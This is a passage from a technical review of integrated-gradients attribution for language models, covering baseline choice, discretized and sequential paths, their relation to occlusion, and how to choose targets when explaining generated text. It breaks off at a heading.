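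The gain in comprehensiveness is therefore better evidence for the mask baseline than the gain in log-odds is. It is also too large to be caused by the test itself, because the score for gradient×input hardly changed.

Enguehard's sequential variant, which blends one word at a time with the baseline token and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, depended much less on which token was used. On DistilBERT and SST-2, its comprehensiveness was 0.466 with the padding token and 0.473 with the mask token. Padding seems to be most harmful when it fills the whole sentence.

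### Erasing with the baseline's own token

Even an unchanged test can favour one baseline. For example, suppose a model scores the two-word text "superb acting" by adding up one number per position. "Superb" contributes 0.6 and "acting" contributes 0.4. A mask token contributes 0 at either position, while a padding token contributes 0.5 at the first and 0 at the second.

With a mask baseline, "superb" scores 0.6 and "acting" 0.4, so the test erases "superb" first. With a padding baseline, "superb" scores only 0.1 and the test erases "acting" first. The output then falls by these amounts:

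| Baseline used for the scores | Word erased first | Fall when a mask token replaces it | Fall when padding replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | superb | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Padding | acting | 0.4 | **0.4** |

Each baseline does better when the test erases words with the same token. In this model, each word's score equals the drop in output that the matching test will measure, so the scores always rank the words in the best possible order. In a real network, the scores only approximate the drops for individual words, but by completeness they add up to exactly the drop in output when the baseline token replaces every word.

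*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found a hint of this in images. On 1,000 correctly classified images, uniform and training-data baselines did better than most others when the test erased the highest-scoring pixels. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test erased pixels by blurring them. The article suggests that uniform baselines might likewise benefit from a test that erases pixels with uniform noise, but does not run that experiment.

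A matched test, which erases words the same way the baseline does, can check whether scores predict the effect of masking a word, but it can't show that masking represents a missing word better than padding does. To show that, a study needs to test every baseline with every erasure method, including at least one that no baseline uses, such as replacing words with other plausible words.

Enguehard's comprehensiveness results may still have this problem. The gradient×input results suggest that the test used the same replacement in both experiments, but they don't show which one. If it was the mask token, the test favoured the mask baseline. If the test deleted tokens or used zero vectors, neither baseline had this advantage and the result is stronger.

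### A different result for agency ratings

By contrast, Aghababaei and colleagues found that the mask token was consistently the worst of four baselines on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measures how far the output changes when only the top-scoring words remain. All four baselines gave very similar results with 300 steps, but the mask token's small disadvantage was statistically significant. The tests used 4,735 short texts from four collections: tweets about COVID-19, very short tweets, sentences from film reviews and sentences from stories about verbal abuse.

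The mask baseline had the smallest approximation error, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total, divided by that total. Zero was a close second, and padding and mean had the largest errors. This check cannot reveal a poor baseline, however. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero because it did well on every measure.

| | Enguehard | Aghababaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
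| Models | DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT classifiers | BERTAgent, built on RoBERTa |
| Target | Sentiment of film reviews | Agency rating |
| Baselines | Padding, mask | Zero, padding, mask, mean |
| Steps | 50 | 300 |
| Erasure | Masks tokens, according to the paper | Removes words |
| Mask compared with padding | Much better | Slightly worse |

These results show that the mask token is not always the best baseline. They don't directly contradict each other, because the models, targets and tests all differ. The type of network probably doesn't explain the different results, since Enguehard found a large gain on RoBERTa too. The number of steps also seems unimportant, because raising it from 50 to 250 only increased Enguehard's comprehensiveness score for BERT with the mask baseline from 0.345 to 0.352.

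The difference could come from how the tests erase words, since replacing words with mask tokens favours the mask baseline and removing them doesn't. This explanation fails if Enguehard's comprehensiveness test also removed tokens.

The way Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words may also have hidden differences between baselines. They used the absolute value of each word's score, which mixes words that support a rating with words that oppose it. Madsen and colleagues' earlier comparison showed that integrated gradients can perform much worse without the sign.

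For a sentiment classifier built on a masked model, the evidence favours a mask baseline over a padding baseline. For other tasks, there is too little evidence to choose between mask and zero baselines, so it makes sense to compute attributions with both and be cautious about words that rank high under only one.

### Models with no token for absence

Most text-generating models are autoregressive, and standard training gives them no token that stands for a hidden word. Enguehard advises using padding instead for models such as GPT-2. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or a zero vector, but neither study tested an autoregressive model.

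Padding is an especially awkward baseline for GPT-2, which has no padding token. Users commonly substitute its end-of-text token, which marked the boundary between documents in training. A row of these tokens represents a series of document endings, which is quite different from a text with unknown words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that neither fallback is valid, because an autoregressive model never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper instead trains a different kind of model. In August 2026, Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that learns to restore text after random tokens are replaced with mask tokens. During training, each block of tokens gets its own masking rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. The model therefore sees blocks with anywhere from almost none to almost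 all of their tokens hidden, a much wider range than BERT's.

This makes the mask token a well-founded baseline for replacing one word or even one block, but less so for a whole prompt. Because the rates are independent, the chance that ten blocks in a row all have a rate above 90% is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. A long prompt made up entirely of mask tokens is therefore very unlike the training data. Whether this matters depends on whether all the tokens move away from the baseline together. The paper's formula describes the path of a single token and doesn't specify whether the others move with it.

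Only the ends of the path are states that the model was trained on, though the paper goes further and describes the whole path this way. In training, a position holds either a real token or a mask token, never a vector 40% of the way from one to the other. Every intermediate step may therefore be out of distribution, even for a model trained on masks.

The Steerling-8B paper avoids this problem by defining a token's contribution as the drop in the output's logit when the mask token replaces that token, which is a form of occlusion. Computing this drop takes one extra forward pass per token and no intermediate vectors. Users can compute it for every token in a short prompt, and for long prompts they can use it to check the integrated gradients on a sample of tokens.

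The same check isn't possible on a standard autoregressive model, because it wasn't trained with a token that marks a missing word. Fine-tuning it on masked text would supply one, but the scores would then describe the fine-tuned model, not the original. For the original model, a matched prompt is the safest baseline when the question is about a specific contrast, such as why the model refused one request and answered another. Without a natural contrast, averaging over random tokens or training texts at least starts from embeddings the model saw in training. A zero or padding baseline takes less compute, but anyone who uses one should repeat the calculation with a second baseline before relying on a word's rank or sign.

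## Do paths designed for text improve on the straight line?

Integrated gradients usually follows a straight line from the baseline to the text, moving every embedding the same fraction of the way at each step. Researchers who work on text have two complaints about this path.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that points on the straight line can lie far from the embedding of any real word. A model is trained on the vectors in its embedding table, so its gradients elsewhere may be a poor guide to how it handles text. Enguehard objects that the straight line changes every word at once. Halfway along it, "the movie was good" is a row of four vectors, each midway between a word's embedding and its baseline. The row may have no clear meaning, or a different meaning from the original sentence.

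These problems need different remedies, because a path that stays close to real words can still pass through nonsense sentences. A path that changes one word at a time keeps most of the sentence intact, but it passes through vectors that match no word.

### Distorted gradients near a zero baseline

Liu and colleagues found a more specific problem with lines that start from zero vectors. They asked which tokens in a prompt raised the logit of "liberal" in Llama 3.2 1B. When they scored tokens by the length of the plain gradient, "Columbia" stood out. Integrated gradients gave the earliest tokens so much weight that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

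To find out why, Liu and colleagues measured each token's gradient at several points on the line. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions, falling off roughly exponentially after that. They attribute this to the "attention sink", the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text whatever it contains. These gradients are so large that they dominate the average over the whole path. Around the middle of the line, function words such as "and" often had the highest values. The pattern resembled the plain gradient only near the real input, where the line ends and the two have to be equal.

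This diagnosis comes from a single prompt, and Liu and colleagues may have made the distortion look worse by scoring each token with the L2 norm of its integrated gradients. Near zero, normalisation layers produce large gradients whose contributions mostly cancel in a signed sum but not in an L2 norm.

Their broader benchmark covers six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage and the last word of a translation. For each task, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients with 20 steps clearly beat gradient×input in only one of the twelve combinations of model and task, translation with Gemma 3 4B, and clearly lost in six. The other five were ties or near ties. With Llama 3.2 3B on the story passages, integrated gradients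 scored −0.69 and gradient×input scored −1.12, where more negative is better.

Part of the deficit depends on how the test erases tokens. On Gemma 3 1B, integrated gradients lost, −0.69 to −1.56, on the story passages when zero vectors replaced the tokens, but tied at about −0.8 when padding replaced them. The Llama deficits remained with padding. The benchmark used only a zero baseline, so it doesn't show whether a better path would have helped or only a better starting point.

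### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren replace the line with a series of points that lie close to real words. If $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th point on the path, the score for dimension $k$ of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{DIG}_{ik}(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x^{(j)}\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\,\big(x^{(j+1)}_{ik} - x^{(j)}_{ik}\big)$$

Each gradient is multiplied by the length of its step, because the steps are no longer equal. With equally spaced points on a straight line, the formula gives ordinary integrated gradients. Completeness also holds, apart from the error of approximating the integral with a sum.

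Sanyal and Ren also require the path to be monotonic, meaning that no dimension may turn back on its way between word and baseline. The method builds the path backwards, from the word to the baseline:

1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table. The main experiments use 500.
2. Choose one neighbour as the anchor. This step is called AnchorSearch.
3. Keep the anchor's value in every dimension where it lies between the word's value and the baseline's. In every other dimension, use a value that is $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline. This step is called Monotonize, and its result is the next point on the path.
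4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has $m$ points.

There are two rules for choosing the anchor. GREEDY takes the neighbour that Monotonize would move the least. MAXCOUNT takes the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range. Suppose the word is at $(1.0, 0.8, 0.6)$, the baseline is at zero, $m$ is 10, and there are two neighbours:

| | Neighbour A | Neighbour B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.7, 0.6, 1.0) | (1.05, 0.9, 0.5) |
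| Dimensions in range | **2** | 1 |
| After Monotonize | (0.7, 0.6, 0.54) | (0.9, 0.72, 0.5) |
| Distance moved | 0.46 | **0.23** |

MAXCOUNT chooses A and GREEDY chooses B.

To check that the path does stay near words, Sanyal and Ren define the word-approximation error, the average distance from each point to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary $V$:

$$\mathrm{WAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\min_{v \in V}\big\|w^{(j)} - v\big\|$$

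Here $w^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th point on one word's path. For DistilBERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2, the error was 0.344 on the straight line, 0.229 with GREEDY and 0.227 with MAXCOUNT. The new paths are closer to real words but still some distance from them, because Monotonize moves each anchor away from the word it started as.

That move may be unnecessary. Enguehard points out that the sum can approximate the integral, and completeness still holds, even when a path doubles back. A path could therefore step from one real word to the next with an error of zero, although long jumps would make the sum less accurate.

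### Results in nine settings

Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three film-review datasets, with padding as the baseline. The table shows log-odds, the change in the log probability of the predicted class after padding replaces the top 20% of words. Each cell gives the score for the straight line, then the score for the better of the two new paths. More negative scores are better.

| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
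|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.950 → −1.259 | −0.738 → −0.826 | −0.670 → −0.879 |
| IMDb | −0.446 → −0.878 | −0.733 → −0.683 | −0.641 → −1.152 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424 → −0.501 | −0.368 → −0.393 | −0.789 → −1.056 |

The new paths did better in eight of the nine settings, all except RoBERTa on IMDb. Sanyal and Ren report the same result for every measure, but their figures are less favourable. On comprehensiveness, the largest gain for RoBERTa was 0.005, on SST-2. On sufficiency, gradient×input did better than either new path in all three BERT settings.

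People also compared highlighted versions of 50 sentences from each of two datasets, ranking them by how well the highlighting justified the model's prediction. They ranked the discretized method significantly higher than integrated gradients. This is evidence that the highlights look sensible to people, but not that they match what the model relied on.

### Is closeness to words the reason?

The gains would support the complaint about off-word points if closeness to words had caused them. Two further results bear on this.

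In one variant, Sanyal and Ren picked each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT, this kept most of the gain:

| Log-odds | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Random word as anchor | −0.834 | −0.474 |
| Random neighbour as anchor | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| Best discretized path | −0.878 | −0.501 |

Using a random word as the anchor gave 90% of the improvement on IMDb and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Choosing at random among the word's neighbours was slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. So searching carefully for a related word adds little. Sanyal and Ren conclude that being near any word is what helps. But random anchors also change the spacing of the points and the order in which dimensions move, and the experiment can't separate these effects from closeness.

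The other result is a correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds, which averaged 0.32 over the nine settings. A positive value means that paths closer to real words did better. Sanyal and Ren call the correlation weak and decline to infer a cause. Individual values ranged from 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST-2 to −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDb. The listed value of 0.00 for RoBERTa on SST-2 appears to be wrong, because the published errors and log-odds give about 0.72, which would raise the average to 0.40. Each setting's correlation rests on only three points (the straight line, GREEDY and MAXCOUNT), so neither average can settle whether paths closer to real words do better.

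Adding points to a discretized path can also make the scores add up less accurately, because each new point is a stop at another word and makes the path longer. On a straight line, more points make the total more accurate. Going from 10 to 300 points raised the gap between the scores' total and the correct total from 2.3% to 11.0% for the discretized path, but cut it from 8.1% to 0.7% for the straight line. Sanyal and Ren address this by inserting midpoints between existing points. Three rounds of this reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, while log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

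### Later paths through embedding space

Sinha Roy and Kundu noticed that a chain of neighbours can end up far from both the word and the baseline. Their method, uniform discretized integrated gradients, starts with equally spaced points on the straight line. For each point, it finds the nearest words, picks an anchor with GREEDY or MAXCOUNT, and applies Monotonize. This keeps the path close to the line and spaces its points more evenly.

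The scores added up more accurately than with the original method. For BERT on IMDb, the median gap fell from 110% to 15%, which is still three times the 5% that Sanyal and Ren treat as acceptable. The two papers report different gaps for the original method on DistilBERT and SST-2, 4.9% in one and 33% in the other.

The uniform method scored 0.389 on comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST-2, compared with 0.301 for the original discretized method and 0.248 for plain integrated gradients. Sinha Roy and Kundu use a mask baseline for their own method, but their SST-2 figures for plain integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison between these two methods changes the baseline as well as the path.

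With a mask baseline, plain integrated gradients scored 0.445 for comprehensiveness in Enguehard's experiments, compared with 0.389 for the uniform path. They also scored higher in the other five combinations of model and film-review dataset that both papers cover. The two papers did not always use the same samples, so the exact margins mean little, but these results give no reason to prefer the uniform path to a straight line from the same baseline.

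Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested a BERT model that finds answers to questions in a passage. With the top half of the tokens masked, their method had a comprehensiveness of 0.742 for the start of the answer, compared with 0.732 for plain integrated gradients and 0.724 for the original discretized method. These differences are small, and the original discretized path did worse than the straight line.

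A path that works well on images can also fail on text. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) breaks the difference between input and baseline into components and adds the largest first. In an image, these tend to be the broad shapes. On ImageNet, this raised an erasure score for one classifier from 0.240 to 0.374.

For text, the method splits the table of token embeddings in the same way. An overlap setting controls how strictly the components enter in order, with high values close to a straight line. The table shows the results for 500 test examples per setting, where higher is better:

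| | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT-base | IMDb, BERT-base | IMDb, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.215 | **0.195** |
| Straight line | **0.272** | 0.268 | **0.228** | 0.162 |
| Spectral, strict order | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.159 | 0.175 |
| Spectral, nearly straight | 0.271 | **0.269** | 0.223 | 0.164 |

Strict ordering did worse than the straight line in three of the four settings. It did better on BERT-large, but gradient×input, which uses no path, outperformed both there. The largest components of an embedding table apparently don't correspond to anything like the outline of a sentence.

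### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard's method addresses the other complaint, that moving every word at once destroys the sentence. It gives each word its own baseline, in which only that word changes. Let $x^{\setminus i}$ be the sentence with word $i$ replaced by the mask token, and let $b$ be the mask token's embedding. Then

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ik}(x) = (x_{ik} - b_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^{\setminus i} + \alpha(x - x^{\setminus i})\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\,d\alpha$$

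For "the movie was good", the path for "good" starts at "the movie was [mask]" and moves only the last embedding. The path for "movie" starts at "the [mask] was good". The method then sums the attributions over each word's embedding dimensions to get a score for the word, and divides every score by the norm of the vector of scores. This division doesn't change the ranking of the words, but it removes information about how strongly the model responded to the text.

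The next table gives comprehensiveness with a mask baseline in the same nine settings. Higher is better.

| | Straight line | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.445 | 0.384 | **0.473** |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.405 | 0.263 | **0.440** |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.345 | 0.287 | **0.392** |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.534 | 0.304 | **0.564** |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | **0.441** | 0.186 | 0.404 |
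| IMDb, BERT | 0.302 | 0.207 | **0.364** |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | **0.341** | 0.273 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.354 | 0.223 | **0.361** |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.307 | 0.293 | **0.390** |

Plain integrated gradients beat the discretized method in every row, on log-odds as well. But with a padding baseline, Enguehard had found the discretized method ahead on comprehensiveness in all nine settings. On average, switching from a padding baseline to a mask baseline raised comprehensiveness from 0.194 to 0.386 for plain integrated gradients, but only from 0.245 to 0.269 for the discretized method.

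The advantage that Sanyal and Ren found therefore depended on a poor baseline. If the main problem with the straight line were its distance from real words, the discretized path should still have done better with a different baseline.

The test probably doesn't explain the reversal. Sanyal and Ren define comprehensiveness by deleting words, which favours neither padding nor mask tokens. Enguehard follows their set-up, and both papers report the same gradient×input score, 0.112, for DistilBERT on SST-2, so they probably use the same test.

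The sequential method did best in seven of the nine settings. It needs a separate path for every word, so Enguehard also compared the methods using equal computation. With BERT on SST-2, the sequential method with 10 steps per word scored 0.373, and plain integrated gradients with the same total number of steps scored 0.351.

The scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a fully masked baseline. On BERT and SST-2, their sum was off by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for plain integrated gradients. Using more steps cannot close this gap, because it isn't a numerical error.

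### Sequential scores are occlusion scores

Only word $i$ moves along its path, so the chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes as

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x^{\setminus i} + \alpha(x - x^{\setminus i})\big) = \sum_k (x_{ik} - b_k)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

The integral of the right-hand side is the word's summed score. The integral of the left-hand side is the output at the end of the path minus the output at the start. Therefore

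$$\sum_k \mathrm{SIG}_{ik}(x) = F(x) - F\big(x^{\setminus i}\big)$$

Before the final division, a word's sequential score is the drop in output when a mask token replaces the word. Occlusion computes this drop directly. For a 25-word sentence, it takes 26 forward passes, one for the original text and one for each masked word. The sequential method with 50 steps computes 1,250 gradients to approximate the same 25 numbers.

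Enguehard states this identity as a word-by-word form of completeness but doesn't include occlusion in the comparison. The experiments can still be read as a test of occlusion with a small numerical error added. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.392 with 50 steps per word and 0.373 with 10. This difference shows the size of the error, since exact integration would give the same score in both cases.

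The test also resembles the score, since comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words and occlusion ranks words by the effect of removing each one. The sequential method's lead is good evidence that it predicts the effect of removing words, but weaker evidence that keeping the sentence intact gives a better account of how the model used them.

The identity settles some other questions:

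- The shape of the path doesn't matter. A route through neighbouring words gives the same total as a straight line, because both run between the same two sentences. Combining the discretized and sequential methods can change a word's score only through numerical error.
- Identical words in interchangeable positions get equal scores. Enguehard's appendix claims that this can fail, using a two-word model in which swapping the words never changes the output. But if both words are "good", masking either one gives the same output, so the two drops are equal.
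- The integrated-gradients score and the masking score in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* agree exactly if the other tokens stay fixed along the path.

### Interactions and redundancy

Plain integrated gradients and occlusion give different scores to words that interact. The earlier model of "not lazy", $F(n, l) = -l + 2nl$, outputs 1 for the full phrase. Masking "not" changes the output to −1, so "not" gets an occlusion score of 2. Masking "lazy" changes the output to 0, so "lazy" gets a score of 1.

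One model of "superb, wonderful" in which either word is enough is $F(s, w) = s + w - sw$. The output is 1 with both words and stays 1 when either is removed, so occlusion gives each word 0.

| Model | Change in output | Plain integrated gradients | Occlusion or sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not lazy", handles the negation | 1 | not 1, lazy 0 | not 2, lazy 1 |
| "not lazy", ignores "lazy" | 1 | not 1, lazy 0 | not 1, lazy 0 |
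| "superb, wonderful", either is enough | 1 | ½ each | 0 each |

Unlike plain integrated gradients, occlusion can distinguish the model that handles the negation from the one that ignores "lazy". But it counts the interaction between the words twice, so the scores total 3 when the output changed by 1. Occlusion fails worse with redundant words, because a reader would conclude that neither "superb" nor "wonderful" mattered. Plain integrated gradients are more useful in that case.

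Enguehard suggests, without testing it, that an autoregressive model could be handled by scoring tokens one at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed and masking the later ones. If every later token stays masked, each score is the change in output from restoring one more token. The intermediate outputs cancel when the scores are summed, so the scores add up to the full difference and completeness returns. But the scores now depend on the order of the tokens. In "superb, wonderful", the first word would get 1 and the second 0.

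### What the path still adds

For someone who wants one signed score per word, the sequential path adds only computation and numerical error. It does provide two things that occlusion doesn't.

It divides the drop in output among the embedding dimensions. Few readers need all 768 numbers for a word like "good", but a researcher might want to know how much of the effect comes from a particular direction in embedding space. The equivalence with occlusion holds only for the signed sum, so taking an L2 norm of these numbers gives a different ranking.

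The path also shows where the output changes. If most of the drop happens close to the mask token, a small trace of the word is enough for the model. If it happens close to the word, a slightly different embedding might have changed the answer. These interpretations depend on out-of-distribution blends of word and mask, so they are less reliable than the total drop, which depends only on the two endpoints.

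The main advantage of plain integrated gradients over occlusion is that each backward pass covers every token, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the text. The sequential method loses this advantage, and the number it produces can be obtained with less computation.

### A test on agency ratings

Aghababaei and colleagues compared the two methods on BERTAgent, the agency-rating model, using texts of up to 64 tokens and a zero baseline for both methods. They left out the discretized method because of the computation it requires and because Sanyal and Ren had found no consistent gain on RoBERTa.

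The sequential method improved only comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about 10 tokens. It never improved sufficiency. Since it also took about ten times as long, Aghababaei and colleagues chose plain integrated gradients.

Redundancy could explain why the advantage disappeared in longer texts. When the test removes the top 20% of a 50-token text, it removes ten tokens at once. Two words that duplicate each other have low occlusion scores, so the test may leave both in place, even though removing both would change the output a lot. In a five-token text, the test removes only one token, and the effect of removing one token is what a sequential score predicts.

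Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because in Enguehard's experiments the sequential method beat plain integrated gradients on full-length IMDb reviews for two of the three models. Aghababaei and colleagues also gave the sequential method only 50 steps on the longer datasets, compared with 300 for plain integrated gradients. Direct occlusion would have removed this difference in steps and needed less computation than either method on texts of this length. Their ranking of words by absolute score may also have hidden differences between the methods.

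When a text is too long to mask each word in turn, the user can pick out candidates with plain integrated gradients from a mask baseline, then mask them singly and in groups. Masking in groups matters most when several words make the same point, because the effect of each may not appear until the others are masked.

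## Which output is being explained when a model generates text?

A sentiment classifier makes one prediction per review, so the usual target is the logit of the predicted class. A text-generating model makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and the answer "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", its input contains the prompt and the three French words it has already written. A user might want to know why it wrote "noir", why it chose "noir" over another colour, or why it wrote the whole sentence, and each question needs a different target.

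### Targets for a single token

For one token, the user can explain the logit, the probability or the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability. The log-probability of token $a$ is its logit minus a term that depends on the logits of all tokens:

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$$

A word in the prompt can therefore raise a token's logit without making the token more likely, if it raises the competitors' logits by the same amount. Suppose that only "noir" and "brun" (brown) can follow "Le chien est", and that a very simple model adds up contributions from the words in the prompt. "French" adds 3 to both logits, and "black" adds 2 to the logit of "noir". Integrated gradients from a baseline without either word give these scores for "noir":

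| Target | "French" | "black" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | **3** | 2 | 5 |
| Log-probability | 0 | **0.57** | 0.57 |
| Probability | 0 | **0.38** | 0.38 |

"French" ranks first when the target is the logit but gets no credit for the other two targets, because it doesn't favor one French word over another. If the English word "black" were also a possible continuation, "French" would regain some credit for making "noir" more likely than "black".

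The gradients of the three targets are related in a simple way:

$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla z_a - \sum_b p_b \nabla z_b, \qquad \nabla p_a = p_a\,\nabla \log p_a$$

At any point, the gradient of the probability is $p_a$ times the gradient of the log-probability. This factor is the same for every input token, so plain gradients and gradient×input rank the tokens identically for both targets. Integrated gradients may rank them differently, because $p_a$ changes along the path and the probability target gives more weight to points where $p_a$ is high.

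Nguyen compared the logit, log-probability and probability as targets on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen computed integrated gradients from a zero baseline for the tokens it chose. The rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. On average, two targets shared only two or three of their top five prompt tokens. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, since OLMoE sends tokens through different sub-networks and can switch between them abruptly along the path.

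The log-probability is a better target than the logit for explaining why a token was likely, because attributing the logit also gives credit to input words that raise every candidate token's logit equally. Attributing the difference between two tokens' logits explains why the model gave one a higher probability than the other. This difference equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the normalizing term is the same for both tokens and cancels.

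### Targets for a whole response

To explain several tokens at once, researchers usually add up their log-probabilities:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ are the response tokens before it. The user feeds the stored response back into the model to score it, rather than generating a new one. Wang and colleagues used this target to fingerprint 239 models. They computed gradient×input separately for every answer option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones, to capture how each model distinguishes between the options.

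With gradient×input, the least probable tokens in the response can dominate the sum. The gradient of $\log p_a$ equals $1 - p_a$ times the gradient of the gap between $z_a$ and a weighted average of the competitors' logits. In a response with three tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.5, the factors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. If the gaps have gradients of similar size, the token at 0.5 contributes about 94% of the explanation. The effect is weaker with integrated gradients, because the probabilities are usually lower near the baseline.

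*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target but runs the model twice, on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words to be explained. It then works backwards through the network, using the average slope between the two runs at each step instead of the ordinary gradient. In the earlier saturation example, where the input goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, the average slope is ½, so the input gets the full score of 1. When two factors of a product both change, each gets half the credit for their joint effect. The scores keep their signs and add up to the change in the response's log-probability.

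In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The comparison didn't include integrated gradients or gradient×input, so it doesn't show how much the averaged slopes improve on them.

A masked-diffusion model fills in masked positions over many denoising steps and has no single next token to explain, so the user also has to choose a step. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) explains the summed log-probability of the completion at a chosen step. The completion is either what the model has filled in so far or a fixed text that the user supplies.

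### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed during the calculation.
- **Output:** the token or text that the score refers to.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right or by denoising.
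- **Eligible features:** which parts of the input can receive attribution.

Fixed text stays in the model's input and still influences the prediction, but it scores zero, like the unchanged markers in the earlier baselines.

Nguyen describes three contracts for autoregressive models. In the translation example, they are:

| Contract | Score | Fixed text | Eligible tokens | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
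| Local next-token | Log-probability of "noir" | None | Prompt and "Le chien est" | What in the available text helped predict "noir"? |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt | Given "Le chien est", what in the prompt led to "noir"? |
| Span-level | Summed log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | The whole answer | Prompt | What in the prompt made this answer likely? |

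The correct attribution depends on the contract. Under the local contract, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", since those words make a French adjective likely, while under the prompt-conditioned contract it goes mainly to "black".

An erasure test should use the same setup as the attribution, altering only the eligible tokens, leaving the fixed text in place and measuring the same score. For a span, this means scoring the original answer again after each change to the prompt, because letting the model write a new answer would test something else.

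### When the model's own words get the credit

In the OLMoE experiment, Nguyen also used absolute values to measure how attribution was divided under the local contract. The model's own earlier tokens received 29%, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's markers, which separate the parts of a conversation, and especially to the marker at the start.

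These figures show only what helped the model predict the next word, and the preceding words of a sentence nearly always help. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false claim. A developer attributes a word in that claim and finds most of the credit on the summary's preceding words and little on the document. A misleading passage in the document may still have led the model to start the sentence. The developer would commit what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy" by concluding that the document played no part and that the model made up the claim from its own earlier text.

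To look for such a passage, the developer should keep the summary fixed up to the false claim, make only the document eligible for attribution, and explain the claim as a span. Changing which tokens are eligible can also change how the prompt tokens rank. When Nguyen kept the earlier output fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and on average just over half of the top five stayed the same.

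The exact percentages are specific to this set-up. The model's own words may well take a larger share in long responses than in these short answers, because the first token of an answer has no earlier output. The template's 36% may partly come from the zero baseline, since Liu and colleagues found that gradients computed near zero vectors concentrate on the first few positions.

### How the prompt acts through earlier output

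Keeping the earlier output fixed prevents the misreading but leaves out the part of the prompt's influence that acts through that output. "French" is why the translation starts with "Le". But once "Le chien est" is in place, the model would probably continue in French without the instruction, so "French" may get a low attribution score for "noir".

The prompt can affect a later token in two ways. First, attention layers carry information forward from the prompt, sometimes through the internal vectors at the positions of generated tokens. A backward pass from "noir" captures this effect even when the generated tokens' embeddings are held fixed. Second, the prompt affects which tokens the model generates, and those tokens become new input. Ordinary gradients don't capture this effect because choosing a token is a discrete step that can't be differentiated.

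The span-level contract recovers some of the missing attribution. Its target includes the log-probability of "Le", so "French" gets credit for raising it. But the target sums the log-probabilities of every token in the response, including tokens that the rest of the text didn't depend on. When a response is a page of reasoning followed by a one-word answer, a user may want to know which parts of the prompt mattered for that answer alone.

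Several methods try to trace such chains. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a matrix of each token's contributions to every later token, for models that process pictures and text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate how the parts of a model's written reasoning affect the log-probability of later parts. Their method needs no gradients, and the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of parts.

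### CAGE

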